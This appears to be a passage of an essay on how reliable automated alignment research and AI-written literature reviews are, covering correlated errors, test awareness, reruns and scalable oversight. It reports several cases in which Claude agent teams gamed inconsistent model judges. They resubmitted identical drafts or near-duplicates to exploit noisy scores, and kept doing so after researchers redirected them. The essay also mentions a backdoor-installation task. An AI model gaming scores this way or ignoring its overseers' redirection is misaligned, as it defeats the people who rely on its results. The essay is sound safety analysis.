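The paper suggests using a Bayesian belief network, a tool from safety engineering. This diagram links each assumption to the findings that depend on it and attaches probabilities to the links. The calculation above is a very small network of this kind, with one assumption and ten findings. An agent could also avoid most of the problem by choosing a few key papers and ignoring the rest, but the reader would then have to trust its choice. The two reviews of food systems by Lahlou and colleagues show how much that choice can matter.

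Sometimes researchers can test a shared assumption. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argues that the company's models became much better aligned during 2025. His evidence includes automated audits, fixed tests and users' impressions. The audits and fixed tests would share a weakness if models behaved better whenever they recognised a test. Anthropic looked inside its models to estimate this effect, then removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested. The model became less aware of tests and less misaligned, and Leike concludes that test awareness plays only a minor role in the improvement. A literature team can report whether anyone has run such an experiment, though it usually can't run one itself.

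### Why errors in automated research may be harder to find

Human researchers also share assumptions and make mistakes that nobody notices, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors in automated research to be harder to find. The paper's abstract leaves out one of them, the volume of research. Most of the five apply to literature reviews, some more strongly than others.

One reason is optimisation pressure. Training on human feedback rewards agents for work that looks right to people, so the errors that survive tend to be those people don't notice. This applies fully to literature reviews, because a model can write a fluent, confident review whether or not its conclusion follows from the evidence.

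Agents may also make "alien" mistakes, which do not resemble human ones. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to check. In a literature review, the search agent in PARIS made a similarly unexpected mistake by saving one-sentence paraphrases instead of abstracts.

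Errors in automated research are also likely to be more correlated, since the agents may share weights, data and training methods. Using models from different providers only partly solves this, because their errors are correlated too.

The large volume of research makes connections between studies harder to trace and pressures reviewers to work quickly. This applies to a system that reads as much as Kosmos does.

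The last reason is that a solution for superintelligence may rely on concepts or patterns that people can't follow. This reason is the least relevant to literature reviews as long as people write most of the papers, because a specialist who doubts an agent's summary can read the source and follow its argument.

The consequences of a mistake differ too. An overconfident review might waste several months of a researcher's time, but other people can criticise it and the author can correct it. The requirement to be right the first time therefore applies only if a developer uses the review to decide whether a powerful system is safe to release. Still, the mistake will be corrected only if someone tests the conclusion or notices the shared assumption, and until then later reviews may cite the conclusion.

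### Why repeating a run is weak confirmation

One way to check an agent team is to run it again. Arcadia Impact, which has its own alignment team, did this and published the results in August 2026 as *Automated alignment runs are hard to study!* In each run, four to six Claude agents worked on a task, usually for about 16 hours, and submitted a couple of hundred findings. The system scored each finding on a test hidden from the agents and posted the result to a leaderboard.

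The task most like a literature review was to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions about AI safety spread to researchers who use it. Language models judged the drafts. The agents soon worked out that the judges were inconsistent and had given the same text scores of 5.75 and 3.0, so they began to resubmit identical drafts, hoping for a lucky score. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers told the agents to try something new, changed the scoring weights and supplied a draft that one of the researchers was writing separately, but the agents always went back to resubmitting.

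Arcadia Impact then repeated the task with a different Claude model, a different number of agents, more time and no human intervention. The agents again resubmitted identical drafts. More surprisingly, the agents in both runs settled on the same main piece of evidence, though nobody had suggested it. They calculated what share of the code changes to Inspect, a software framework for testing AI models, came from Claude.

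When two teams of Claude agents with the same instructions choose the same obscure statistic, it may show only that the models search in similar ways. It does not show that the authorship of code is good evidence about where researchers get their opinions. The same choice might be a sign that the statistic was important if two human researchers with different backgrounds had made it independently.

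A repeated run does help with random error. Suppose that every run shares a bias *b*, and that each also has an independent random error with variance *σ*². The expected squared error of the average of *n* runs is

*b*² + *σ*²/*n*.

More runs shrink the second term but leave *b*² unchanged. A rerun adds almost nothing to the odds discussed earlier if it would probably have reached the same conclusion whether or not that conclusion was true. To reduce the bias, a team would have to change what causes it, for example by using different search terms, documents or benchmarks.

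Convergence isn't always a bad sign. In another task, agents had to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour with a specific trigger, that would survive further training. The test was too easy, so the agents designed harder ones and eventually found a method that worked. In a rerun with one fewer agent, the agents noticed the same problem and tried equivalent strategies. Here the agents could test their method by attacking the backdoor, which gave the researchers better grounds for confidence than the agreement between runs did.

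Arcadia Impact also found that its researchers judged some runs too favorably and others too harshly. In a third task, on teaching a model new concepts, a researcher who knew the subject well reported that every agent had stayed focused. But one agent had submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row to take advantage of noise in the score. For the repeated blog-post task, the researcher dismissed the whole run, although one agent had gathered data from the Alignment Forum for a time. Arcadia Impact suspects that researchers who already have a view of a run ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect to find. The agents' descriptions of their work also became harder to understand as the runs went on.

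These three case studies come from one organisation and all use Claude models. The instruction to argue for a fixed conclusion may also have encouraged the agents to game the score. The case studies show how reruns can share a fault, but not how often this happens.

### Replies to the argument

Much of the published discussion comes from people close to the paper. Griffin contributed to its content and Leike commented on it. Irving and Pfau have since helped found Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research, whose launch post in June cites the risks of automation that the paper describes. So agreement among these people shouldn't count as several independent endorsements.

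Leike made one of the main arguments on the other side in a post four months before the paper appeared. He concedes that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. But he argues that automated researchers could still do a great deal by working on problems with a measurable goal, such as the share of a performance gap that a method closes. For other problems, people could write a scoring guide and refine it until it was hard to game. Chen and colleagues take a similar approach in their work on measurable alignment failures.

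This reply is convincing for many experiments, but choosing the measure still requires some of the judgement. One reader of *Alignment is not solved* objected that the performance-gap score does not reflect the hard part of the problem. Arcadia Impact found that its best runs were those in which agents did not focus on raising a score. A literature team can measure whether quotations are accurate and whether sources support its sentences, but it has no comparable score for whether ten papers justify a conclusion.

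Leike also suggests asking models to replicate their most interesting results many times, which would reduce random error but not a shared bias. Pfau objected in a comment on the post that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. He added that all research involves so many small judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, that nobody can check them separately. Leike agreed that correlated errors were a concern but thought most of these small judgements mattered little. He expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, so they could adjust the agents' instructions to work around such errors. That would work for errors people notice, but the argument from optimisation pressure is that people would miss some.

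Another reply is to break a hard judgement into easier ones, a common approach to scalable oversight. In AI debate, for example, two agents argue until a person has to judge only one crucial point. Bowkis and colleagues agree that this helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. In a review, it is easier to decide whether one benchmark measures honesty than whether a training method makes models honest. But experts will still disagree about some parts, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to an ordinary one. Existing methods also lack a satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

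Developers could instead train agents on tasks with checkable answers and rely on the skill to generalise. For example, they might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it could then design a better test. But the agent would learn only what the existing tests measure, so good predictions won't help if those tests don't measure honesty well. Researchers also can't confirm that the skill has transferred unless they have some way to judge the harder task.

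The paper suggests using completed research too recent for a model to have seen in training. A team of agents could read only the papers published before a decisive experiment and predict its result. Researchers could then check, over many cases, whether the team's confidence was justified. This would test conclusions more directly than a citation score does, but only for questions that were later settled.

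Resolution proposes to combine mathematical theory with experiments because the two screen out false progress in different ways, much like two benchmarks with unrelated weaknesses. Its founders say their theories will be simplified, so even a formal proof would leave some doubt that an experiment could reduce. They are also not confident that automation will work in time.

Human reviews share many of these faults. People follow intellectual fashions, reuse convenient benchmarks and count related studies as separate evidence. A commenter on Griffin's post noted that people also find alignment difficult without a measurable goal. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating empirical alignment research because much of it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. That is some reason to trust specialists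 who check an agent's review of experiments, but less reason to trust a review of conceptual arguments.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has these problems but claim that automation will probably make them worse. They propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with help from agents. Researchers could adapt this to literature reviews by giving specialists and agent teams the same papers, several of which depend on one unstated assumption. They could then compare how often each group noticed the assumption and how much each group lowered its confidence as a result.
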